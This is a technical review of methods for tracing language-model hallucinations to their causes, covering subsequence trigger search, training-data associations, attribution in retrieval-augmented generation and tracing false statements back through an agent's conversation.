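Allowing gaps matters because the words that together trigger a hallucination may be far apart. In one example, a text describes a successful singer born in New York and continues "He is El". A correct ending would be "vis Crespo", since Elvis Crespo was born in New York. Olmo 7B, a 2024 model, can write "ton John", although Elton John is English. Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" makes "ton John" more likely. Elton John wrote songs for that film, so the suspected trigger is "Lion King … El", even though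 the sentence says only that the singer never watched it.

Sun and colleagues measure the strength of such a link with an association score:

Ψ(o, s) = log [P(o in the output | s in the input) ÷ P(o in the output)]

Here o is the false output and s is a subsequence of the input. Both probabilities are taken over a wide range of inputs, not just the original prompt. Suppose 2% of all outputs contain "ton John", and the share rises to 40% when the input contains "Lion King … El". The false output is then 20 times as likely, so the score is log 20, or about 3.0. A score of zero means the subsequence makes no difference, and a negative score means it makes the false output less likely.

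### Adding up competing associations

A prompt contains many subsequences, and some may favor the right answer while others favor a wrong one. Sun and colleagues combine them by adding their scores:

log P(o | prompt) = log P(o) + Σₛ Ψ(o, s), for every subsequence s of the prompt

In the singer example, "born in New York" supports Crespo and "Lion King" supports John. The model makes an error when the wrong name has more total support. If one misleading association is much stronger than any association supporting the right name, the model will be confidently wrong. If neither name has much support, as with a very rare fact, the outcome is close to chance. This comparison assumes that both names are about equally common in the model's outputs. Elton John is far more famous than Elvis Crespo, so his name would probably have an advantage even without any trigger.

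The formula also requires the subsequences to occur independently of each other, both in general and among the inputs that lead to the false output. Overlapping subsequences can't be independent, because any text that contains "Lion King" also contains "Lion" and "King". Suppose the two words only ever occur together, and together raise the probability of "ton John" from 2% to 40%. Then "Lion", "King" and "Lion King" each have a score of 3.0, and the formula multiplies 2% by 20 three times, which gives a probability of 16,000%.

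A prompt of 20 tokens has over a million subsequences, and most of them overlap with many others. The formula is therefore useful for picturing competing influences, but not for calculating a real probability. The search doesn't depend on the sum, since it scores each combination separately.

Sun and colleagues also prove that a transformer, the type of network used in these models, could represent subsequences internally. In their construction, one attention head at "King" attends to an earlier "Lion" while another copies "King", and a unit becomes active only if both are present. The next layer can join two pairs into a group of four, so the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the subsequence's length.

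The resulting representations point in nearly perpendicular directions, which the paper cites as support for the independence assumption. But perpendicular directions inside a model don't imply that words occur independently in text. The proof also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training produces them.

A separate derivation, for a simplified network, suggests why misleading associations might win. The push that training gives to an association is at most proportional to

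how often the subsequence occurs × the gap between the model's prediction and the training data

Suppose one subsequence occurs in 1% of the training examples and the model's prediction is off by 0.1, while another occurs in one example in a million and the prediction is off by 0.9. The limit on how strongly training can adjust the model is about 1,100 times higher for the common subsequence, even though the model is much more wrong about the rare one. The model can therefore learn a common but misleading pattern well and a rare true fact poorly. *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* describes a related effect in reasoning, where multi-step paths that a model follows often during training collapse into shortcuts.

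### How the search works

The association score would require every possible input, so the search uses altered versions of one prompt:

1. Software replaces randomly chosen tokens in the prompt with tokens that have similar embeddings. "Born" might become "died" or "married", and "6" might become "5". It makes 512 altered prompts.
2. The model answers the altered prompts, and the software records which answers contain the false output.
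3. The software scores each single token of the original prompt by how often the false output appears when that token is present. It keeps the 20 best.
4. It extends each of those by one more token from the prompt, scores the new combinations, and again keeps the 20 best.
5. It repeats the previous step until the combinations reach a set length or stop improving.

Keeping several candidates at every step is called beam search. If the software kept only the best one, it would miss any good combination that starts with a weaker token.

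Here are invented counts for the Gleditsch question. Of the 512 altered prompts, 64 (12.5%) lead to an answer with "1927".

| Tokens present | Altered prompts | Answers with "1927" | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | 256 | 33 | 13% | 0.03 |
| win | 256 | 60 | 23% | 0.63 |
| Nobel | 256 | 62 | 24% | 0.66 |
| win … Nobel | 128 | 58 | 45% | 1.29 |

"When" makes almost no difference, and "win" and "Nobel" have a much larger effect together than either has alone. A method that gives each token one number can't show this interaction directly. The overall rate of 12.5% is the same for every row, so ranking the combinations by score or by share gives the same order.

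Longer combinations appear intact in fewer of the altered prompts, so there is less data on them. If each token has an even chance of being kept, a combination of five tokens is intact in about 16 of the 512 prompts, and a combination of ten is intact in fewer than one on average. Replacing fewer tokens would leave more combinations intact, but the altered prompts would then all resemble the original.

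Replacement tokens are also hard to choose. Sun and colleagues decided against using a language model to fill the gaps because its guesses vary too little. For example, it might write "ple" after "ap" every time. Tokens with similar embeddings vary more, but they often preserve the meaning. The closest tokens to "years" include "decades" and "months", and those closest to "Raymond" include "Ray" and "Robert".

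If any man's name would lead to the false answer, replacing "Raymond" with "Robert" won't prevent it, and the search will give "Raymond" a low score. This is plausible because Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) found, in *Stochastic Chameleons*, that irrelevant words in a prompt can mislead a model through the class they belong to, not only through their exact wording.

### A paper from October 2014

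In the clearest example, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o without web search was asked to summarize a research paper, given only its address on arXiv, where researchers post papers. The address belonged to a paper on memory networks, but GPT-4o described "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization", a famous paper on training neural networks posted there two months later.

The search selected ten tokens. Most came from the address, including the digits "1410", which stand for October 2014 on arXiv. The search selected only one of the four digits that identify the paper within that month. It also selected "ar", apparently a fragment of "Summarize".

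Sun and colleagues then put these tokens into new prompts. One consisted mostly of random words in several scripts, and another was about a cat jumping over the moon. All of them included something like an arXiv address from October 2014, with different final digits, and GPT-4o mentioned Adam every time. The error therefore didn't depend on the request for a summary or the exact paper number. The model plausibly had no memory of the paper itself and named a well-known one from around the same date.

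Confirming that the date matters would also require trying addresses from other years. If an address from 2019 also brought up Adam, the trigger would be arXiv addresses in general. The paper reports one answer for each new prompt and notes that GPT-4o might name other famous papers in practice.

### Testing the combinations on new prompts

For a larger test, Sun and colleagues used HALoGEN, a 2025 collection of 10,923 prompts designed to expose hallucinations. They used six of its nine domains, split one of them into its two parts, and took 100 prompts from each of the seven sets. They picked the prompts whose false output recurred most often when the model answered them repeatedly. The results therefore apply only to errors that the model tends to repeat.

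The models were Olmo 7B and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, apparently also from 2024. For each prompt, the search chose half of the tokens. Software then built new prompts of the original length that contained those tokens in order, and filled the remaining positions in four ways:

- BERT, an older language model, predicted the missing tokens.
- Software inserted random tokens.
- GPT-4o-mini filled in the blanks.
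- ChatGPT wrote a new sentence around the chosen tokens.

Each combination was tested on 100 new prompts, 25 for each of the four methods. Its reproducibility is the share of answers that contained the original false output, averaged over the methods.

For comparison, the researchers chose half of the tokens using attention weights, a gradient method, and two methods that alter the prompt, LIME and ReAGent. LIME removes tokens at random and fits a simple formula to the effects. ReAGent replaces tokens with a language model's predictions, but it was too slow to finish on Llama within ten days.

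The table gives reproducibility in percent. The best alternative can be a different method in each row.

| Type of prompt | Llama 70B, search | Llama 70B, best alternative | Olmo 7B, search | Olmo 7B, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importing code packages | 47.5 | 34.0 | 39.7 | 33.5 |
| Biographies | 29.0 | 4.9 | 17.3 | 1.0 |
| False presuppositions | 18.7 | 6.1 | 57.6 | 28.1 |
| Prime numbers | 70.4 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 25.3 |
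| US senators | 42.9 | 11.1 | 30.1 | 13.7 |
| Counting items | 86.8 | 58.4 | 75.5 | 64.1 |
| Scientific references | 30.1 | 14.7 | 48.4 | 27.4 |
| Average | 46.5 | 19.8 | 42.5 | 27.5 |

The search did best in every row of the table. Its average was more than twice that of the best alternative on Llama (attention) and about one and a half times that of the best alternative on Olmo (the gradient method). In both models, the false output recurred more than 20% of the time when only a quarter of the original tokens remained and the rest were random.

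This test favors the search, because the search chooses tokens by how often the false output returns in altered prompts, and the test measures nearly the same thing with different alterations. The new prompts do show that the search wasn't just fitting its own 512 examples. But the other methods are designed to identify the tokens that influenced the answer to the original prompt, and they could do that well and still score badly here.

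Without a random half of each prompt as a control, we can't tell how much of the 46.5% depends on choosing the right tokens. On the counting questions, every alternative method reached at least 50%, which suggests that the false output returns easily whichever tokens remain.

In every test, software replaced tokens only in the question and left the instructions unchanged. The prime-number prompts, for example, told the model to answer yes or no and to give a factorization if the answer was no, so a string of random words containing a number can still lead to a false factorization. Some of the effect that the test attributes to the chosen tokens may come from these instructions.

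### When the repeated words are no longer false

The test checks whether the same words appear in the new answer, but those words may be true there. When asked how many planets have the letter "l" in their names, Llama listed Mercury, Mars and Neptune, none of which contains one. The false output to reproduce was "Neptune". One new prompt led the model to list planets whose names contain a "t", so "Neptune" was correct. Another mentioned no letter, and the model listed seven of the eight planets, including Neptune. Both are among the published examples of a reproduced hallucination.

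Something similar happened with a prompt that contained the false statement that AD means "After Death" and a request for references supporting it. The words to reproduce were "Anno Domini", from one of the references Olmo listed. Olmo's new answers correctly gave "Anno Domini" as the meaning of AD.

Other repetitions are real errors. Olmo output 103 and 101, whose product is 10403, as the factors of the prime number 10463. When a new prompt mentioned the telephone number 12310463, it output 103 as a factor again, which was also wrong. The published examples are too few to show how often a repetition was harmless. A stricter test would check whether the new answer was false in its own context, as HALoGEN's software does for the original answers.

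### From a general trigger back to one answer

Even a reliable trigger may not explain the answer a developer wants to diagnose. The search can return shorter combinations, but the main results are for half the prompt. For a 20-token question, that is ten tokens, and the developer would still have to work out which of them matter.

A trigger that works across many prompts may also have played no part in the original one. Suppose that "Lion King" often leads a model to name Elton John. If a prompt mentions both the film and a knighted English pianist, the description of the pianist might be enough to produce the name. The search could still select "Lion King", because it works in more contexts. Conversely, a word may matter only because of the words around it. In the Gleditsch question, "win" may trigger a false date only next to the name of someone who never won. Counting how often the error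 returns is therefore not enough to find the cause of one answer when a prompt has several sufficient triggers, or several that work only together.

The search returns its best combination even when no strong trigger exists. If a model invents a date because it knows nothing about the subject, different prompts may lead to many different dates, and the top tokens could then score highest largely by chance. Low reproducibility on new prompts would be a warning of this, so that check is worth running before trusting a trigger.

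*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) compared how well the search and other methods explain particular answers. The test prompts were short, and in each one a word settles the meaning of another. In one, the user is in a forest, sees a trunk, and asks whether it is an automobile part. A model that answers "Yes" has missed the clue in "forest". The researchers turned each method's result into a short explanation and had language models rate how well it accounted for the answer.

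The paper's own method decodes the model's hidden states into words at every layer, then replaces prompt tokens to see how those words affect each other. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The models in the forest test were very small, with 135 million to about 1 billion parameters. The Gemma 2 models are from 2024.

| Method | Prompts like the forest example | HALoGEN, Gemma 2 2B | HALoGEN, Gemma 2 9B |
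|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Subsequence search | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Activation patching | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Distributional semantics tracing | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

The search again did much better than attention, but slightly worse than activation patching. These ratings are weak evidence about causes because the judges saw the prompt, the model's answer, the correct answer and the explanation, but nothing from inside the model. They could only judge whether an explanation was plausible, and an explanation that mentions the forest sounds plausible whether or not the model used that word.

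### Links to the training data

If triggers work because a model has learned associations from text, those associations should appear in its training data. Most developers don't publish that data, but Olmo's is public. Sun and colleagues searched about 400 million documents of 4,096 tokens each. For every trigger they calculated

documents with the trigger followed by the false output ÷ documents with the trigger

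They compared this share with how often the trigger reproduced the false output in Olmo. The correlation was 0.72, so the training frequencies statistically account for about half of the variation in reproducibility.

Part of this correlation could arise without any link between trigger and output. A word such as "France" is common both in documents and in a model's answers, so it would have high values on both measures whatever the trigger was. The association score corrects for this by dividing by how common the output is, but this comparison doesn't use it. Repeating the comparison with association scores on both sides would be informative. Because gaps are allowed, the words could also come from unrelated parts of a long document.

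Stronger evidence comes from changing the training data. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes, including birth city and employer. To control how strongly surnames predicted these attributes, they based each attribute on the person's surname with probability ρ and otherwise chose it at random. They then trained models on descriptions of half of these people.

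The researchers also trained the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. As ρ, the strength of the association, increased, the models gave that answer less often and recalled facts about familiar people less accurately. Only ρ changed, so it must have caused both declines. A surname can therefore trigger an invented answer because of patterns in the training data. Larger models, with up to a billion parameters, did no better than smaller ones.

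When ρ is 0.9, though, guessing from the surname would be right about nine times in ten for people who follow the same pattern. The model's guess is reasonable, but the problem is that it is worded as a fact.

One of Olmo's errors looks like a natural case of this. Olmo described Marie Alexandrine Becker, a Belgian poisoner, as a French writer born in Paris. The search selected "bio", "Marie" and "rine" as the trigger for "born … France". Given a new prompt about a "Marie Perrineau", Olmo described an actress born in France. The French-sounding name may have been enough to produce the French birthplace.

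When associations were strong (high ρ), entropy and probes on hidden states were also much worse at detecting the invented answers. Wang and colleagues saw the same trend on real factual questions in GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 30B, both from 2025. They estimated association strength by how often the people and things in the question and answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. GPT-5 and other models were also more confident and consistent when this overlap was high. The overlap is only a rough substitute for ρ, because the people and things in true facts often appear together too.

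If models learn similar associations from similar text, the same prompts should mislead many of them. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models the same prompts designed to provoke hallucinations in code. The choice of prompt explained 34% of the variance in the outcome. Shared training data could be one reason, but some prompts may simply be harder for every model.

To check a suspected trigger, one can also look for the documents it came from. *OLMoTrace* (2025) matches passages in the answers of newer Olmo models to their full training data, about 4.6 trillion tokens for the 32B model, and displays the matching documents. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) counts phrases in a corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens to test whether the counts help predict hallucinations. Both search for unbroken phrases, so they could find a sentence that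 credits Elton John with songs for *The Lion King*, but would miss a pattern like "Lion King … El" when other words separate its parts.

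## Splitting each token's probability between documents, question and model weights

A model that learned a misleading association in training may still answer correctly if the prompt contains the right information. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) relies on this. A search adds passages to the prompt, and the model should answer from them rather than from memory.

A language model can still hallucinate when it is given retrieved documents. *SoK* (2026), a survey of RAG systems, cites hallucination rates of up to 33% for legal research tools that use retrieval. The search may return passages that are on topic but don't contain the answer, or passages that contradict each other. The model can also overlook a good passage.

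*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses the term "grounding violation" for any answer that the documents don't support, even if it is true. A test of accuracy alone would miss unsupported answers that are true. To find unsupported tokens, researchers have tried to measure how much of each token's probability comes from the documents and how much comes from the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

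### Stored knowledge against the documents

Each layer of a language model has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention consists of several units called heads, each with its own attention weights. The feed-forward network then processes each token's hidden state separately. Earlier research suggests that feed-forward networks store much of the model's factual knowledge.

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) used this division to study RAGTruth answers from Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. Its document score measures how similar the hidden state of the token being processed is to the hidden states of the 10% of document tokens that an attention head attended to most. Its stored-knowledge score measures how much each feed-forward network changes the model's provisional next-token probabilities.

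In 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, the average document score was higher for sound answers than for hallucinated ones. In the later layers, the stored-knowledge score was higher for hallucinated answers. The researchers concluded that models hallucinate when feed-forward networks add too much stored knowledge and the model loses information that certain heads had copied from the documents.

Randomizing the attention of the suspected heads, or multiplying the output of the suspected networks by ten, reduced the probability of sound answers more than the same changes to neighbouring parts did. So the model needs these parts to work normally when it writes sound answers. But a tenfold change is far outside normal use, so the test doesn't show that these parts caused the original hallucinations.

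Results for citations give reason to doubt that heavy use of stored knowledge is a general sign of error. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) had two 2024 models, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, write reports with numbered citations, and examined the token for each number. The feed-forward networks changed the hidden state more at correct citations than at false ones, perhaps because stored knowledge can confirm what a document says. ReDeEP's two scores together separated correct from false citations with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67. Each model produced only about 100 false citations.

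### Reading the probability after each component

*TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides each token's probability among seven sources instead of comparing two. The method relies on the way a model builds up a hidden state, starting with the embedding of the most recent token and adding the output of each attention block and feed-forward network. After the last layer, the model rescales the sum in a normalization step and converts it into next-token probabilities.

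Lu and colleagues convert the unfinished hidden states into probabilities too:

Φ(h, y) = softmax(hW)ᵧ

Here h is a hidden state, y is the token the model went on to write, and W is the matrix that gives every vocabulary entry a raw score. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so Φ is a provisional probability for y at that stage.

A component's contribution is the provisional probability after it minus the one before it. The contributions add up to exactly the final probability, because the intermediate provisional probabilities cancel out.

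Software then divides the contribution of each attention block among its heads. Head k gets the share

exp(zₖ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zₖ is the amount by which the head raised or lowered the raw score of y. Each head's amount is then split in proportion to its attention weights on the question, the documents, the earlier output and the most recent token.

Suppose a document gives 1929 as the year of Gleditsch's appointment, and a toy model with one layer and two heads has written "She became professor in". The provisional probability of "1929" starts at 0.01. Attention contributes 0.40, raising it to 0.41, and the feed-forward network then raises it to 0.56. The final probability is 0.50.

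Head A raised the raw score by 1.1, and head B left it unchanged. Since exp(1.1) is about 3 and exp(0) is 1, head A gets 0.30 and head B gets 0.10. The percentages in the table are the heads' attention weights.

| Source | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 0.30 × 80% + 0.10 × 20% | 0.26 |
| Question | 0.30 × 10% + 0.10 × 30% | 0.06 |
| Earlier output | 0.30 × 10% + 0.10 × 40% | 0.07 |
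| Most recent token ("in") | 0.30 × 0% + 0.10 × 10% | 0.01 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.56 − 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Final normalization | 0.50 − 0.56 | −0.06 |
| Initial embedding | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **Total** | | **0.50** |

### From seven numbers per token to one verdict

A large contribution from the feed-forward networks is normal for "the" but suspicious for a name. Lu and colleagues therefore sort the words of an answer into 18 parts of speech, such as nouns, verbs and numerals. They average the seven contributions within each group, which gives 126 numbers per answer. A classifier built from decision trees uses these numbers to predict whether the answer contains a hallucination.

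The table shows results on RAGTruth and on Dolly, a set of 100 answers. Llama 2 and Mistral date from 2023, Llama 3 from 2024 and Qwen3 from 2025. ReDeEP's figures are for a version that compares passages instead of single tokens.

| Dataset | Answers from | TPA, F1 | TPA, AUROC | ReDeEP, AUROC | Best other method, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Llama 2 7B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
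| RAGTruth | Llama 2 13B | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| RAGTruth | Llama 3 8B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| RAGTruth | Mistral 7B | 0.87 | 0.91 | not tested | 0.84 |
| RAGTruth | Qwen3 8B | 0.60 | 0.82 | not tested | 0.79 |
| Dolly | Llama 2 7B | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Dolly | Llama 2 13B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Dolly | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The Dolly figures for ReDeEP come from the ReDeEP paper. Lu and colleagues list 0.51, 0.58 and 0.37 instead, which seem to be correlation coefficients from a neighbouring column. Another entry in their AUROC column is negative, which is impossible for an AUROC. With the ReDeEP paper's figures, ReDeEP does better than TPA on both Llama 2 models, though differences of 0.02 or 0.03 mean little with 100 answers.

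On RAGTruth answers from Llama 2 7B, TPA's F1 of 0.72 is only a little higher than the baseline of 0.67 from perplexity (a measure based on average surprisal). Perplexity had that F1 even though its AUROC was 0.51, no better than guessing.

In the Llama 2 and Mistral models, the classifier relied heavily on how much the documents contributed to nouns, and a low contribution pointed to a hallucination. In Llama 3 8B, the most important feature was the documents' contribution to prepositions and similar words. When the final normalization contributed heavily to numerals, this pointed to a hallucination in Llama 2 7B but to a sound answer in Llama 2 13B. Lu and colleagues suggest that larger models may use the final normalization differently.

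### Why an exact sum doesn't identify a cause

The reversal may have a simpler explanation. The method defines the contributions so that they add up exactly, and they would do so for any series of readings that ended at the final probability. Lu and colleagues leave the final normalization out of their provisional readings, whereas ReDeEP includes it in every reading. If TPA also included it, the last reading would already equal the final probability, and normalization would always contribute zero.

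The classifier uses this number, since removing it lowered F1 by 5.8 points for Llama 3 8B. But the number may simply reflect the model's confidence, so the drop isn't evidence that normalization produces false numerals.

The order of the components also affects how much credit each one gets. Suppose only two tokens are possible and one of them starts with a probability of 1.8%. A component that multiplies that token's odds by 7.4 raises its probability to about 12%, and a second component that does the same raises it to 50%. The first gets credit for 10 percentage points and the second for 38, although both have the same effect on the odds.

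The division among heads is harder to defend. In the Gleditsch example, head B did not change the score of "1929" but still got 0.10. It would have got the same amount if head A had done nothing and head B had lowered the score by 1.1, because the formula depends only on the difference between the two heads' effects on the score. A head that lowers a token's score therefore gets positive credit whenever its attention block as a whole raised the token's probability.

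Splitting a head's credit by attention weight adds another error, since the weights don't show what information the head carried over. Sun, Zang and colleagues examined hallucinated answers from Llama 2 7B and found that attention was on the relevant passage in 77.5% of cases, as judged by GPT-4o. In such cases, TPA could credit the documents for a token that contradicts them.

Good detection scores don't show that the attributions are right. *LUMINA* (2025) points out that nobody had tested whether the scores from ReDeEP and a similar method reflect actual use of documents and stored knowledge. According to *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), an ordinary probe on hidden states does about as well as ReDeEP on RAGTruth. Singh and colleagues got even better results with reading models, whose internal states can't show what caused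 the original model's error.

TPA also doesn't identify which tokens are false. It calculates contributions for each token, but its classifier receives only averages. If the documents contribute 0.26 to each of 39 nouns and nothing to one invented name, the average for nouns falls only from 0.26 to 0.25. Lu and colleagues leave attribution for phrases and spans to future work.

### Taking the documents away

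Removing the documents is a more direct way to measure their influence. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) runs a finished answer through an open-weight model twice, once with the documents and once without, and subtracts one hidden state from the other for each answer token. A classifier trained on labelled tokens then scores each token from the difference.

A token can depend on the documents indirectly. If an answer copies two prices from a document and then adds them, the total may draw mostly on the copied prices, which are now part of the output. TPA would count this as a contribution from earlier output. CORTEX estimates how much of the documents' influence reached a token through earlier tokens, and also gives this estimate to the classifier.

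On the question-answering part of RAGTruth, CORTEX scored a token-level AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94 with three reading models from 2023 to 2025. A probe that used only hidden states from the run with documents scored 0.88 to 0.89. The gap was wider in average precision, which is a more suitable metric when errors are rare. CORTEX scored 0.55 to 0.59 and the probe 0.39 to 0.42. Part of CORTEX's advantage came from a smoothing step that makes neighbouring tokens more likely to get the same label.

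This classifies each token, which TPA doesn't. But the difference reflects all the documents together, so it can't identify the passage or word responsible. It also measures how the documents influence the reading model, which may not be the model that wrote the answer.

### Tracing relevance back to the source

Relevance propagation does assign a score to each input token. It starts with the model's score for an output token and passes it backwards, layer by layer. In a simple layer, input i receives

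Rᵢ = Σⱼ (wⱼᵢxᵢ ÷ zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here xᵢ is the input, wⱼᵢ is its weight in unit j, zⱼ is that unit's total and Rⱼ is the relevance to be divided. If a unit adds 6 and −2 to get 4, and its relevance is 4, the inputs receive 6 and −2. This preserves the total, as TPA does, but gives a negative score to an input whose contribution has the opposite sign to the unit's total. The rules for attention account for the information a head carries as well as its attention weights.

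Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied this method to RAG in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*. They distinguished linking tokens, such as "the" and "which", from substantive tokens, such as "preheated oven" in an answer about baking scones. In their heat maps, linking tokens depended mostly on earlier words in the same sentence, while substantive tokens also depended on the more distant retrieved documents. Hallucinated substantive tokens showed the same pattern as linking tokens, depending mostly on earlier words in the sentence.

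Hu and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate when they treat substantive content as linking text. This agrees with TPA's finding about nouns, but their evidence is a handful of heat maps. The pattern could also result from the error, since an invented detail has no source in the documents.

One method for detecting hallucinations divides the documents and the answer into fragments, then builds a "reasoning graph" by linking each answer fragment to the earlier fragments with the highest relevance. In one example, the answer explained how to make sesame milk and cited the second passage, although none of the passages explained how. The graph linked the explanation mainly to the first and third passages and to the model's own earlier output.

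A small language model then takes each answer fragment with its strongest sources and classifies the fragment as hallucinated or not. If the share of hallucinated fragments is above a threshold, the software flags the whole answer. The model receives the text of the fragment and its sources but not the relevance scores, so it may succeed just by comparing the texts. Choosing the sources by ordinary text similarity would be a useful control.

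The method had an F1 of 76.6% on RAGTruth answers from the 7-billion-parameter Llama model and 81.8% on answers from the 13-billion-parameter one. These scores seem to measure how well it identifies correct answers, whereas the scores for several competing methods seem to measure how well they identify hallucinated ones. Of the 13-billion-parameter model's 989 answers, 590 were correct, so labeling every answer correct would give an F1 of about 75%.

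Unlike Lu and colleagues, Hu and colleagues tested whether their attributions matched the model's behaviour. On 100 samples, they added or blocked source fragments in order of relevance. The highest-scoring fragments affected the probability of the answer fragment more than fragments in random order did. This suggests that the scores reflect real influence, at least on average. But a passage can strongly influence a false sentence without being the reason it is false. For example, blocking a passage about Gleditsch's career would probably change the probability of both the right year and a wrong one.

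## Tracing a false statement back through an agent's conversation

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many turns, exchanging messages with a user and calling tools such as a booking system. Before it makes a false statement, it may have looked up several records and summarized them. The statement may be based directly on one of those summaries, even though the underlying information entered the conversation twenty turns earlier.

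Most attribution methods take the false words and score everything that came before them in a single pass. In an agent's conversation, such a pass often traces the error only as far as the agent's own summary. If the summary contains the wrong value, the model can copy it from there without drawing much on the original record.

### A refund claim with four turns behind it

*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that helps a passenger cancel a trip. In turn 28, the agent tells the passenger that "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". This statement is based on turn 24, where the agent worked out that the passenger was eligible. It did so by combining the passenger's health reason for cancelling (turn 23) with an insurance entry in a record (turn 9). The agent had found that record through a series of lookups that began with the user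 ID in turn 3.

A single pass from the refund claim gave its highest score to turn 27, where the booking system confirmed the cancellation. That confirmation doesn't mention insurance, so it can't help a reviewer decide whether the claim is true. The pass missed both the health reason and the user ID. Nothing in the example suggests the claim is false, but a reviewer would need the whole chain to check it.

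### Repeating the attribution

Tokengeist repeats the attribution from each turn it finds:

1. Software splits the text before the chosen words into sentences, and an attribution method scores each one.
2. Each earlier turn gets the score of its highest-scoring sentence. The software keeps the three turns with the highest scores.
3. If the user wrote a turn, or it is part of the system's instructions, that branch of the trace ends there.
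4. If a turn is the result of a tool call, the software moves to the assistant turn that made the call. It needs no attribution for this step, because the model didn't write the result.
5. If the assistant wrote the turn, the software goes back to the first step and explains that turn from the text before it.

A branch can have at most eight links. The software then drops any link that scores less than 85% of the strongest link from the same turn. If three links score 0.10, 0.09 and 0.04, the cutoff is 0.085, and the first two remain.

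After the first round, the software explains whole turns, not just the relevant words in them. If turn 24 had also mentioned a hotel booking, the trace could pick up the source of that too.

*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) makes the target more specific by adding a question, such as which policy governed a cancellation or where a booking number came from. The paper's system found the right source for 64.5% of questions, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But on questions about where a value came from, the system was right 36.5% of the time, compared with 67.7% for Claude. In 73.3% of its errors on those questions, the system picked a later mention of the right information. In one case, an agent found a ZIP code in a customer's order history at step 12 and reused it at step 17, and the system picked step 17.

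### Five ways to score the sentences

Tokengeist works with any attribution method, and Tang and colleagues tried five. One of them is ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues introduced in *ContextCite* (2024). It works like LIME but removes whole sentences, and it fits this formula to the probability p of the chosen statement:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) ≈ b + Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it isn't, b is a constant, and the weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 altered prompts were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

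ContextCite looks for sentences that led to a statement, whether or not they support it. If a model hallucinates by misreading a fact, no sentence supports the resulting statement, but ContextCite should still find the sentence that the model misread.

The drawback is that every new statement requires dozens of extra runs. AT2, from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry's *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), instead performs 32 removals in advance on each of 2,000 training examples and learns how well each attention head predicts their effects. To score a new sentence, it adds up the heads' attention to that sentence, weighting each head by how well it predicted those effects.

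Of the other three methods, one averages attention over all heads equally. *AttnTrace* (2025) measures attention repeatedly on random parts of the text. The last method uses a small separate model to compare the meaning of each sentence with that of the target, so it doesn't need access to the language model's internals.

### How many sources the traces reach

To test the traces, Tang and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,970 target spans from 685 conversations. Of these conversations, 109 come from ConFETTI, which covers tasks such as hotel booking and banking. The other 576 come from TauBench, where GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, served customers of an airline or a shop. Each target has a reference graph linking it to earlier turns. The longest chain in a graph averages 3.6 links in ConFETTI and 6.9 in TauBench.

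Four small open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 did the attribution: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Phi-4-mini and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The main measure, source recall, is the share of the original sources in the reference graph that a trace reaches. With averaged attention, a single pass reached 11–38% of these sources, depending on the model and dataset, while Tokengeist reached 82–94%.

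The table gives averages over the four models on TauBench. Link F1 measures how well the links in a trace match those in the reference graph.

| Scoring method | Source recall, single pass | Source recall, Tokengeist | Link F1, single pass | Link F1, Tokengeist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | 15.4% | 86.9% | 18.8% | 52.5% |
| AT2 | 19.9% | 86.2% | 18.1% | 54.5% |
| AttnTrace | 28.1% | 64.8% | 11.9% | 20.8% |
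| ContextCite | 24.0% | 78.2% | 17.1% | 48.6% |
| Similarity of meaning | 39.8% | 76.5% | 10.3% | 14.7% |

Scoring by similarity of meaning found over three quarters of the sources without using the model's internals, but it got most of the links wrong. Tracing back repeatedly therefore seems enough to reach most sources, but working out how the information travelled requires better scores.

Part of the gain comes from how the test was designed. A single pass can return at most three turns and no links between earlier turns, so it can't reproduce a long reference graph. Tokengeist's traces on TauBench contained about 18 turns on average, apparently before weak links were dropped, and whole conversations averaged about 27. A longer list includes more sources even if it is poorly chosen. A fairer comparison would let the single pass return as many turns as the full trace.

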